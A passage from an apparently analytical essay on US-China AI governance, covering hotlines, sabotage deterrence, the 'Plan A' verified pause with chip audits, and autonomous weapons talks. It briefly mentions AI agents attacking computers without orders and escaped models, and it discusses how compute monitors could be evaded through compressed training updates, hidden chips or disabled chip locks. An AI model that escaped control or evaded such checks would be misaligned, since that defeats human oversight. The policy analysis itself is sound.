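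Lonergan thinks the September agreement makes more sense as a set of confidence-building measures than as arms control. Such measures are voluntary steps to reduce tension and the risk of accidental escalation by making rivals more transparent to each other and helping them communicate. The United States and the Soviet Union used them during the Cold War, including the hotline to which some have compared the new channel.

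Suppose a swarm of American AI agents attacks Chinese computers without orders, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's. China initially thinks an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely. If the United States promptly reports 90 percent of real accidents and falsely reports 30 percent of deliberate attacks as accidents, a report raises China's estimate of the chance of an accident to 75 percent. If the United States always reported deliberate attacks as accidents, China would learn very little from its reports.

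With the same figures, hearing nothing over a hotline would lower the chance that an incident was an accident from 50 to about 13 percent. If officials failed to use the hotline, an accident could therefore look more like an attack than it would if no hotline existed. To avoid this, companies would have to tell their own government about an escape quickly, and the two governments would have to agree on which incidents require a call. Berkowitz notes that they have not said which incidents would qualify.

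Both sides will limit what they disclose, because a useful warning about an escaped model has to describe what the model can do, and a rival could learn from that. China also has reason to say little because former American officials hoped to gain insight into its weaknesses.

George Chen, a consultant quoted by Ng, suggests starting with something easier, such as farm trade, to build trust. This resembles Jervis's advice to break a bargain into small steps. But buying soybeans reveals little about whether a government would keep a promise about AI, because the temptation to cheat on farm trade is much smaller. Sharing methods for testing models would be a better first step, since each side could check whether the other's tests work.

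### Pressure to slow down

Salib and Simon Goldstein want the United States to trade "throttling" for pacing by threatening to throttle China to get a deal in which both countries slow down. Chip restrictions show how such pressure could affect the bargaining.

In the example above, suppose new restrictions would cut the follower's chance of winning from 25 to 15 percent. Racing would then be worth only 0.05 to the follower, so the follower would accept a smaller share than before. Racing would be worth 0.75 to the leader instead of 0.65, so the leader would demand more. Avoiding a race would still save the two sides 0.2 in total. The threat of restrictions therefore improves the leader's terms without increasing the total value of an agreement.

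A threat could still help if China is refusing because it overestimates its chances or expects to gain by waiting. But China must also believe that slowing down would bring relief. Washington tightened its chip restrictions just before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said afterwards that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the restrictions would stay whatever China did.

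Threats to withhold chips also lose force as China finds alternatives. Bessent reported few Chinese orders for the H200 as China tries to develop its own chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the new restrictions to test the improvement in relations, on which any pacing deal would depend.

### Warning signs and brakes

Under Wagman's proposal, the two countries would stop training larger models only when both saw a danger they had agreed on in advance. For example, they might choose a test of whether a model can copy itself to outside computers and keep running there. If any model in either country passed, both would stop until they had agreed on safeguards.

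A pact of this kind could help governments that disagree about the danger. Suppose each side would lose 2 units of benefit by stopping. The worried government thinks the warning sign has an 80 percent chance of appearing within three years, and the unworried one thinks the chance is 10 percent. The unworried government expects to lose only 0.2 units by making the promise, so it can sign without changing its mind about AI. If the sign does appear, that government will have more reason to worry than before.

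A country would be most tempted to cheat just when the brake was due. If its model passed the test, it would probably be ahead, and it could keep the result secret or avoid running the test. The pact would therefore need compulsory tests that both sides trusted, and no court could enforce them. Each government would also have to catch any cheating while it still had time to respond. Plan A, a proposal for a verified pause, depends on similar checks.

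Confidence-building measures require far less of governments. Lonergan's analysis supports the view that the United States and China can make the race safer but cannot slow it. Bessent expects them to compete while working together to reduce risks. In September, the Atlantic Council warned against counting on Trump and Xi to slow AI down.

This is a fair description of what they have agreed so far, but safety and speed are connected. Some safety measures slow development, because companies need time to test models and fix the problems they find. Others may make governments more willing to race. In the earlier example with a catastrophe worth −20, a 10 percent risk produced a stag hunt and a 5 percent risk produced a prisoner's dilemma. Halving the risk would therefore remove each side's reason to hold back if the other did. The safer race is a clear improvement if the two sides would have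 raced anyway, which is more likely on the evidence of 2026, but it is worse than no race if they would otherwise have stopped.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of restraint that requires no agreement. A state can sabotage a rival's bid for dominance through AI, and the prospect of sabotage deters the rival from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argue that the major AI powers are already in this position. Sabotage could begin with spying and covert interference with a training run, then escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and finally to physical attacks.

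For this to work, states must be able to recognise a bid for dominance. They can see large data centres, and Epoch AI's study shows that even outsiders can estimate a site's capacity. But the same buildings could be used to train a superintelligence or to answer customers' questions. A breakthrough in methods could also give a project a large lead without any new buildings.

Suppose a rival has a 5 percent chance each year of making a bid for dominance, and intelligence agencies raise the alarm in 90 percent of the years with a bid and 10 percent of the years without one. Only about a third of their alarms would be real, so a government that acted on every alarm would mostly sabotage ordinary projects.

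Governments must also be willing to carry out the threat. In a simple example, a real bid for dominance would succeed if nobody interfered, sabotage stops it half the time, and losing to a dominant rival is as bad as war. If a third of alarms are real, sabotage prevents defeat in about 16 percent of cases, so it is worth attempting only if its risk of causing war is lower than that. A government that was certain the bid was real could accept a risk of up to 50 percent. Better intelligence therefore makes the threat more credible, and openness could protect harmless projects.

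Even successful sabotage may only delay a rival. A company can rebuild a data centre, repeat a training run or keep copies of a model elsewhere, so the saboteur may have to attack repeatedly. Covert interference is less likely to start a war and works best when the victim does not suspect it, but a threat deters only if the rival knows about it in advance. The side that is behind has more reason to use sabotage, because it is more likely to lose the race. It may also find sabotage harder as the leader's AI gets better at defending computer networks. If it expects to lose its chance, it has a reason to strike early.

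Under this scheme, protecting an AI project makes both sides less safe, whereas protecting nuclear missiles can make them safer, because a country whose AI project nobody can sabotage is free to pursue dominance. A rival may see new defences around a data centre as preparation to seek dominance, and attack before the defences are finished.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make the steps of escalation clear, build data centres away from cities, and allow more transparency. These measures could reduce misunderstandings and casualties, but they would not remove the incentive to strike early.

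The threat could nevertheless push both sides towards an agreement. In the bargaining example, suppose fear of sabotage and war raised each side's loss from racing from 0.1 to 0.25. The leader would then do no worse by letting the follower catch up. But the threat works only by making the race more dangerous for everyone, and that danger would remain if bargaining failed. Sabotage is therefore better as a last resort to back up a verified agreement than as a substitute for one.

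### How a leader could signal restraint

A state that is behind has less reason to sabotage the leader if it does not expect the leader to abuse its power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how a leading state might signal that it would not abuse a decisive advantage. Promises alone are weak evidence, because a state that planned to dominate its rivals would make the same promises.

A signal of peaceful intent is convincing only if an aggressive state would lose more by sending it than a peaceful one would. Suppose any state would gain 3 from being trusted. If a peaceful state loses 1 by sending the signal and an aggressive state loses 5, only the peaceful one benefits overall. For example, a state could give up defences that would let it disarm its rival's nuclear forces. It would lose little if it never meant to threaten its rival, and a great deal if it did. It could also require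 several independent bodies to approve any use of its most powerful AI, and let foreign observers confirm that the rule was in force.

Sharing medicines or income from AI is a less revealing signal, because peaceful and aggressive leaders give up about the same amount by doing it. But sharing makes coming second less disastrous, as in Tan's proposal to share the prize. In the bargaining example, the follower would accept second place if it were sure of getting more than 15% of the benefits.

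A state with a decisive advantage could take back almost anything it had given, so the leading state would need to send such signals while its rival could still resist. It would preferably also give something the rival could keep, such as computing capacity of its own, but that would shorten the lead that the American government is trying to protect.

Personal trust between leaders is a poor safeguard. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". But Trump's term ends in January 2029, and the next president could use any advantage the United States had gained by then.

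## Plan A: a verified pause and how long it could last

A pause that has to outlast changes of government needs inspections that work even when leaders distrust each other. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, described in detail what such a pause might involve. Its *AI 2040* is a year-by-year story in which the United States and China act together and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group calls its proposal Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, the group gives something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

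In the story, the two governments reach their deal in 2029. Companies keep training better models for several years, under a capability ceiling that both governments raise together. In 2035 the governments pause development at the level of top human experts. Huge numbers of these systems, confined to guarded data centres, then work on how to align more capable AI, and development restarts in 2040. If the problem is still unsolved, the governments can extend the pause.

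Plan A's writers would rather not extend the pause for long. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, gives three reasons in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Arms agreements tend to collapse eventually, a hidden project would catch up given enough time, and better chips and algorithms will one day let a small laboratory train a dangerous system.

### Declaring, counting and auditing

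Each country would first declare where its AI chips are. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99 percent of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare. The biggest data centres use the output of entire power plants, so a country would struggle to hide one.

Inspectors would then count the chips and compare the totals with the makers' records. New chips are fairly easy to follow, because only a few companies design them and few factories can make them. Auditors from both countries would work in those factories and check that every shipment went to a licensed site. They would trace older chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Plan A estimates that inspectors would find 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Alexander.

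Auditors cannot tell what chips are doing just by counting them, so they would also have to distinguish training new models from serving customers. One way is to limit how much data each rack of chips can send. Chips training a model together constantly exchange updates to its weights, while chips serving customers mostly send text. At 10 megabytes a second, a rack would need about 28 hours to send one full update for a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight. Developers can compress their updates or send them less often, so such a limit would slow secret training but might not stop it.

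Auditors could also rerun a random sample of the computations. Devices on the network cables would record what goes into and out of a rack, and a separate computer would repeat the sampled computations to check that an approved model had produced the recorded output. If auditors recheck one computation in a thousand, a cheat who runs 3,000 forbidden ones has a 5 percent chance of escaping notice.

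Training would be legal only at audited sites, so inspectors could treat a large training run anywhere else as evidence of a violation, whatever its purpose. Under New START, a missile outside its declared locations was similarly evidence of cheating.

Companies would also have to publish their architectures, training methods and alignment techniques, though customers' conversations would stay private. Outside researchers could then spot dangerous methods, and a company would gain less from a breakthrough that its rivals could copy. A hidden project could copy it too. In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, one of the plan's authors estimates how much a hidden project would gain under three versions of the rule:

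| Openness of research | Progress that a hidden project could use | Safety-relevant information that reaches the public |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all training code and algorithms are public | 38% | 90% |
| Isolated auditors release redacted reports | 24% | 40% |
| Isolated auditors send out almost nothing | 7% | 0% |

Plan A favours the first version because it would let the public judge whether a model is safe, even though it would give cheats some help.

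Kokotajlo puts the initial cost of the monitoring hardware at single-digit billions of dollars, plus 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data centre. A $10 billion data centre would therefore cost an extra $10 million to $100 million. These sums are small by the industry's standards, so cost is unlikely to stop the plan.

### Making the gains reversible

Plan A lets compute grow during the agreement. With more chips, developers can use methods that are safer but less efficient, such as models that reason in words people can read. Governments can also guard chips more easily than ideas. If the deal collapsed, however, the same chips would make the race that followed much faster.

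Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* quantifies this danger. In the story, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

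The plan would make the new compute easy to destroy. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. Each side's chips would need regular encrypted permission from the other to keep running. If the deal failed, both countries would lose the new data centres and be left with smaller stocks of chips, in roughly the same proportions as before the deal. The authors chose sites near the rival because the owner could not hope to defend them and would destroy its own machines rather than let the rival capture them. They hope this would make bombing unnecessary.

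Forethought doubts that either government would destroy the other's data centres in response to cheating. China would not attack American data centres because it would lose its own in return, just as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear attacks. The cheating side could also copy its models elsewhere before the attack, and it could rebuild quickly unless its rival also destroyed its chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. A government that hesitated for a few days might be too late.

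Forethought therefore leans towards freezing the supply of chips first and letting capabilities rise slowly through better methods. Governments could add chips later if this approach proved too dangerous, but would find it very hard to scrap existing chips. This is a good reason to start with the freeze, although hidden projects can acquire leaked methods far more easily than they can acquire data centres. One participant in the AI Futures Project's online discussion of the plan also prefers to restrict the supply of chips, and expects this alone to provide an extra 15 to 30 years in many cases.

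### A stricter treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, wants to stop much earlier. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, require monitoring of any run above 10²², track chips and restrict research.

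These limits cover training runs far smaller than those at the frontier. A thousand Nvidia H100 chips, each performing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach the banned level after 29 days. Ten such chips would reach the level that requires monitoring in the same time. Plan A would allow much larger runs at audited sites but would limit what the resulting models could do.

A limit on operations is clearer than a judgement about capabilities, and clear terms helped past arms agreements last. MIRI's draft treaty would also require a larger sacrifice. MIRI acknowledges that the treaty would give up useful AI and the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors, but considers a race to superintelligence worse.

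Plan A's authors disagree about a longer halt, which they call Plan S. One of them wrote in the online discussion that Plan S might be better than Plan A. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that it is worse, because any deal may collapse before a long halt has achieved much, and because safety researchers learn more from advanced systems than from early ones.

### Chips that enforce the rules

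Governments could build part of the monitoring into the chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) distinguishes controls on where hardware goes from changes to its design ("hardware-enabled mechanisms").

The simplest such mechanism reports a chip's location. A trusted computer sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. The method fails if someone extracts the key or takes the chip apart without leaving a trace. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares it with ordinary inspections, which could begin at once but require access to the data centres. American legislators introduced bills in both houses of Congress in May 2025 to make location checks compulsory for chips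 under export control, according to an analysis from Fudan University.

A more ambitious design is a chip that stops working unless it regularly receives permission. Plan A lets each country withhold that permission from its rival's new chips. A country could then enforce the deal in minutes, whereas restarting its own programme in response to a violation might take months. But a state that could shut down its rival's economy might threaten to do so in an unrelated dispute, and a flaw in the mechanism could let a third party shut down the chips. A country planning to break the deal could also try to disable the mechanism in its own chips first.

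### Why the response window shrinks

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* tests whether two countries would keep a pause like Plan A's. Suppose the leader stops while a follower six months behind secretly carries on. The follower learns partly from its own research and partly by copying the leader. Copying gets slower as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy. If δ is the share of the remaining gap that copying closes each month, and *u* is the ratio of copying to own research at the start, the follower catches up after

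ln(1 + *u*)/δ months.

With *u* = 3.9 and δ = 0.13, a paused leader has about 12 months, twice the original lag.

This simple formula leaves out the growth of compute. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, with or without a pause, and that research speed grows with the square root of compute. A follower that broke out after complying with the pause for two years would therefore do research four times as fast as one that broke out on the first day. It would start from the same distance behind but need only 5.74 months to catch up, instead of 12. Extra compute does not speed up copying, so the time does not fall all the way to a quarter.

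The response window shrinks with the catch-up time, so monitors have to find a breakout sooner. Gan works out whether this is still worth paying for. In the main example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1, and an undetected breakout 3.2. A country that breaks out and is too slow to escape detection ends up in the race. Breaking out therefore does not pay if

1 + 2.2 × (chance of escaping detection in time) ≤ 2.5,

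which means that the chance of escape must be at most 68 percent. If monitors make *m* findings a month on average, at random times, the chance of escape over a window of *w* months is e^(−*mw*), so *m* has to be at least 0.383/*w*.

Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, and monitoring subtracts 27*m* from that gain. Neither will accept a net loss, so *m* can be at most 0.0556. Both conditions hold only if the window is at least 6.89 months long.

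| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Findings needed per month | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring (a race is worth 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitors could still deter a breakout, but each country would be better off racing than paying the monitors.

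Deterrence in this sense is weak protection, because about two in three attempted breakouts by a government would still succeed. To cut that to one in ten, monitors would have to make findings six times as often at the start of the pause. That would cost more than three times what either country gains from cooperating.

### What moves the date

Other assumptions bring the last workable month forward or push it back:

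| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| A country needs two months to restart after an alarm | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Equal countries, with a 12-month lead decisive | 12.4 |

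Matched safety research makes the pause safer, which raises the value of cooperation and weakens the temptation to cheat. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation holds until too little of the planned 36 months remains for a side that cheats to catch up before both sides restart.

Plan A's pause is meant to last 60 months, but compute would grow more slowly during it than Gan assumes. According to Forethought's account of the story, compute doubles only every one to three years after 2034. If it doubles every 18 months, and the starting lag and catch-up time stay the same, the last workable month under Gan's equations is about month 50. But China would have nearly caught up by 2035, and if the two sides are equal and a 12-month lead is decisive, the last workable month is about month 31. On these figures, slower compute growth would prolong the pause more than halving the cost of monitoring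 would, though it might not be enough by itself.

Most of Gan's inputs are assumptions. The follower's lag, its catch-up time and the 18 months that full-speed development takes come from the AI Futures Project, so the model is not an independent check on that group's forecasts. Gan chose the growth of compute, the cost of monitoring and the value of control over AI, and notes that there is no evidence to guide the last choice. In the example, the pause begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, which is earlier than it would begin under Plan A.

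Gan also assumes that a follower gains something decisive as soon as it passes the paused leader. In the main example, the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, because it develops faster once it restarts. If only being first to build that AI mattered, a secret advance by the follower would not be decisive.

How long the pause lasts also depends on how dangerous AI is. Gan's payoffs assume a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race. The AI Futures Project's figures imply 80 percent, and at that level a race would at first be too dangerous for the threat to restart to be believable. Safety research makes the threat believable after 6.1 months, but cooperation then holds only until month 10.4. If the risk is 28 percent, the pause is worth less to both sides, and cooperation fails almost at once unless monitoring becomes cheaper.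 The central result, that growing compute shortens the response window, holds in all these cases, but the dates change.

### When only one country slows down

Gan also tests rules that a leading country might adopt while its rival keeps racing. Some of them raise the danger for everyone:

| What the leader does | Chance of catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger from the other | Chance if both run to completion |
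|---|---|---|
| Races | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Spends 5% of compute on research and 25% on safety throughout | 41% | 86% |
| Does research only with models some months old | 87% | 97% |
| Slows down whenever the monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% | 99% |

With no rival, the last two rules would make the leader safer. The ceiling would cut its risk from 75 to 65 percent, and using older models would cut it to 68 percent. But both rules slow the leader most near the end, when its systems are most dangerous. The follower then catches up and develops equally dangerous systems without the same precautions. Amodei has proposed a rule of this kind, under which companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model in research. Its effect would depend on the length of the wait and on how quickly Chinese developers followed.

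The increase in risk depends on the assumption that whichever country finishes first can end the danger from the other, for example by defending everyone against the other country's AI. If both countries run to completion, the increase disappears, as the last column shows. A government that doubted the assumption would have less reason to worry about these rules, but it would also expect much less benefit from a pause. Even after a mutual pause of 24 months, the risk is 79 percent if both countries then run to completion, compared with 7 percent if the first to finish ends the danger.

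### Hidden chips

Nobody can prove that a country has no secret data centre. Smuggling shows how many chips can escape official notice. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's compute.

That would matter less by the time of the deal, because the world's stock is growing so fast. In the Plan A scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and 660,000 would be 0.3 percent of them. Plan A estimates that a competent Chinese project could hide about 0.5 percent of the world's compute. If research speed is proportional to the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, a project with a hundredth of a rival's chips would need ten years to do what the rival could do in one. Alexander reports a similar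 estimate, that a hidden project would take more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

This reply gets weaker as a pause goes on, because the hidden project keeps advancing while the open ones are paused. Inspection also gets harder as the total number of chips grows. A secret project with 500,000 chips would be 0.25 percent of a stock of 200 million but only 0.025 percent of a stock of 2 billion, so inspectors would have to account for a larger share of all chips to rule it out. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates a risk of about 20 percent that a covert project overtakes those in the deal, or comes close enough to force them to respond.

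### Better algorithms

A limit on compute becomes less restrictive as developers learn to do more with less. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders have typically overestimated the amount.

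Researchers disagree about the speed of this progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 3.5 a year. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, which puts models that took different tests on one scale, estimates a factor of about six. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks only at the model that reached each level with the least compute, and estimates a factor of 16 to 60. The last measure is the most relevant to a treaty, because a cheat only needs to match what others have already done.

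| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until 10²⁴ operations achieve what 10²⁶ do now |
|---|---|
| 3.5-fold | 3.7 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years |
| 16-fold | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years |

Even MIRI's strict limit would therefore allow models as capable as today's frontier models within about four years at any of these rates. But the rates all come from a period when researchers had more compute every year. Whitfill and colleagues argue that new algorithms depend on large experiments. In their model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. Kaplan likewise calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. So controls on all of a developer's chips could slow the discovery of better algorithms, while a limit on single training runs would not restrict the experiments needed to find them.

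To handle the remaining progress, MIRI's draft restricts research, whereas Plan A publishes new algorithms and lets governments forbid the dangerous ones. Because the algorithms would be public, a cheat could start using the forbidden ones at once. A critic in the online discussion wanted penalties for sharing such research and proposed that American and Chinese officials monitor each other's laboratories. Another participant pointed out that both governments would then learn of any highly efficient algorithm and could run it in secret. One of the plan's authors added that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Neither approach offers much protection if someone discovers a way to build superintelligence on a few machines.

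### Tools that do not exist yet

Parts of Plan A, including declarations, factory audits and visits to data centres, could begin at once. Alexander thinks the devices that check what chips are doing still need one to two years. The hardware company Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot that records the traffic of a single rack of Nvidia chips and repeats part of the computation. In an early test of a related technique, erasing a rack's memory to stop secret training from carrying over took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes untouched.

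Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the AI Futures Project concedes that many essential systems do not exist. Going from one rack to 99 percent of the world's AI compute is a very large step, especially when a government with expert-level AI may be looking for weaknesses. But the deal in the story is not due until 2029, and governments can start building the tools before they agree on anything. The American think tank IFP recommends that government and industry prototype them together, share test hardware, fund prizes and build one fully verifiable data centre.

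### Inspectors as spies

Friedman also objects that each side must trust the other not to use inspections for spying. Plan A avoids part of the usual trade-off between transparency and security by requiring companies to publish many secrets in advance, including their algorithms, so inspectors would have no need to steal them. Model weights and customer data would stay secret.

Inspectors can protect weights by limiting how much data their equipment may send out. At one kilobit a second, a thief would need about 250 years to copy a model with a trillion weights. That limit does not protect a sensitive conversation or an unpublished idea, which might fit on a page. Alternatively, the inspected country could supply the checking computer. The inspectors would then see only coded fingerprints of the data, but they would find it harder to establish that the program was not secretly training a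 model. Researchers have proposed ways to check this but have not yet shown that they work at full scale.

### Reasons to keep the deal

Even perfect monitoring would not give a country a reason to comply. Friedman argues that the plan does not explain why either state would go on accepting the deal as technology, leaders and relative power change. *AI 2040: Is It Actually a Deal?* makes the related complaint that the plan details how governments would see each other's compute but contains no procedures for making decisions. Under the plan, national regulators are expected to compare their rules openly and negotiate until they match. That would help with misunderstandings, but it would not settle a dispute over whether a model was safe enough to raise the ceiling.

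Before the deal, the United States has about 80 percent of the world's compute and China has 8 percent, according to Forethought's account of the story. By 2040 the shares are 35 and 20 percent, and both countries know the same algorithms. If the two sides destroyed their new data centres, the old ratio of chips would return, but China would still know the algorithms. An American president who expected the deal to fail eventually would therefore have a reason to leave the deal while the American lead was still large.

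The reply in Plan A is that both countries would gain so much from safe AI that neither would want to risk it. China would also get a near tie in a race it was losing, and the United States would get protection from its own systems as well as China's. Gan's model only partly supports this reply, because a follower with less to gain is harder to keep in the pause. If the leader would win 55 percent of control in an open race instead of 50 percent, the last workable month falls from 18.9 to 10.8.

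One Plan A author estimates a 50 percent chance that the deal breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, the agreement has a slightly less than even chance of surviving intact from 2029 to 2040. Negotiators could improve those odds by planning for the response window to shrink. Gan suggests requiring faster detection as the pause goes on, or scheduling the restart before the window becomes too short.

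## Autonomous weapons: the Geneva talks and armies run by AI

Plan A's inspectors would look for data centres that are too large to hide, but an autonomous weapon's software can run on a small chip inside a drone. Armies already use weapons that need very little human input, and in November 2026 governments gave themselves two more years to draft rules for them.

### Why armies hand decisions to machines

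If a ship's radar picks up a missile 20 kilometres away flying at one kilometre a second, the crew has 20 seconds to respond. Machines react faster than people, so for decades navies have let some defensive guns fire automatically.

A remotely piloted drone also depends on a radio link, which the enemy can jam. Many drones in Ukraine carry software that can steer them for the last part of the flight. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and the drone keeps following it if the signal drops. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), a study for the think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar estimated that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. An army that had needed five to ten drones for each hit would need one or two.

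Jamming alone does not justify letting a machine choose its own targets, since a pilot can still choose them. Some drones, for example, avoid jamming by trailing a thin fibre-optic cable back to the pilot, although the cable limits their range.

A stronger reason for full autonomy is the number of drones an army can fly at once. If each drone needs its own pilot, an army with 10,000 pilots can fly 10,000 drones. If software lets each pilot supervise 20, the same army can fly 200,000. Machines also reduce an army's own casualties.

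An army has more reason to automate if its enemy does, because soldiers who approve every shot may lose to machines that fire without approval. It also gains by automating even if its enemy does not, so the two armies are in a prisoner's dilemma unless the weapons endanger the side that uses them. They sometimes do, as in 2003, when highly automated American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three airmen.

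Two automated forces that face each other could also start a fight by mistake. A daily chance of one in 10,000 would add up to about 31 percent over ten years. This shared danger can turn the dilemma into a stag hunt, but only if both governments take it seriously.

### From Ukraine to the Pentagon

Semi-autonomous drones that people still control remotely are killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). The UN attributes 80 percent of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026 to drones.

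It is less clear whether any army has gone further. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say armies in a few conflict zones have used drones that strike independently. Larson's *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that experts know of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people. Both accounts can be true, because a drone that finds and attacks a radar or tank by itself is also autonomous. It is also hard to establish after a strike whether a person chose the target.

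The American government is encouraging its forces to use AI more widely. Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, describes a January 2026 memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for removing bureaucratic barriers to military AI. Under the memo, AI agents would be used in everything from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution".

Anthropic refused to license its models for fully autonomous lethal weapons until it could be sure that the weapons would not fire on civilians or friendly soldiers by mistake. In February the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk and struck a deal with OpenAI the same day. OpenAI's national security chief says the company provides its models only through the cloud, so nobody can build them directly into weapons. Anthropic's refusal still had little effect on the Pentagon, because a rival was ready to take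 its place. Hiebert quotes Luke Barnes of New York University, who expects a race to the bottom if the best contracts go to the first company willing to cross an ethical line.

The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October (Stanciuc 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). The command is meant to unite the Pentagon's drone efforts but is not yet operating. The target date for it to start is 1 October 2027, according to an internal memo of 30 November that DefenseScoop reported on in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (December 2026).

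Hiebert reports that Georgetown University researchers studied thousands of the Chinese military's procurement requests since 2022. They found that the military was building prototypes of AI that can pilot uncrewed combat vehicles and strike targets on land, at sea and in space. Chinese state television has shown armed robot dogs in combat drills.

China is also pushing to use humanoid robots in military training. A humanoid that can climb stairs, open doors and handle soldiers' equipment in an exercise has many of the skills it would need in combat. In July 2025 a commentary in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, warned that faulty humanoids could kill indiscriminately and called for research into the ethics and law of using them.

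### A competition to adopt

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre argues that American and Chinese competition over military AI should not be called an "arms race". He reserves the term for rivals that drive each other to increase military spending unusually fast, and AI took up a very small share of defence budgets. Companies develop most of the technology, and both armies can get much of it. The advantage therefore goes to the army that adopts it best, by finding good uses for it, testing it, and changing how its units train and fight.

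If Scharre is right, a cap on spending would restrain neither side. He mainly worries that officers who believe they are in a race will skimp on testing and field unsafe weapons. Hegseth's order to remove barriers makes that worry more pressing, though some of the barriers may be pointless paperwork.

The competition can still be an arms race in the broader sense, because two armies can both become less safe by rushing unreliable weapons into service, even if neither spends much on them.

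### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. In 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, asked states to agree by 2026 on bans and restrictions on these weapons.

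A group of government experts worked on possible rules from 2024 to 2026. Its draft of July 2026 would ban any weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as the laws of war require. It would also require human judgement and control, and testing in realistic conditions. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. In September the experts adopted a weaker version.

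On 22 October a coalition of 50 states, including France and Germany, asked for a strict mandate to negotiate. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting, describes their plan for 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty, both in 2027.

The deciding conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia objected to the agenda and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates continued informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

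| Time | Proposed task for the experts |
|---|---|
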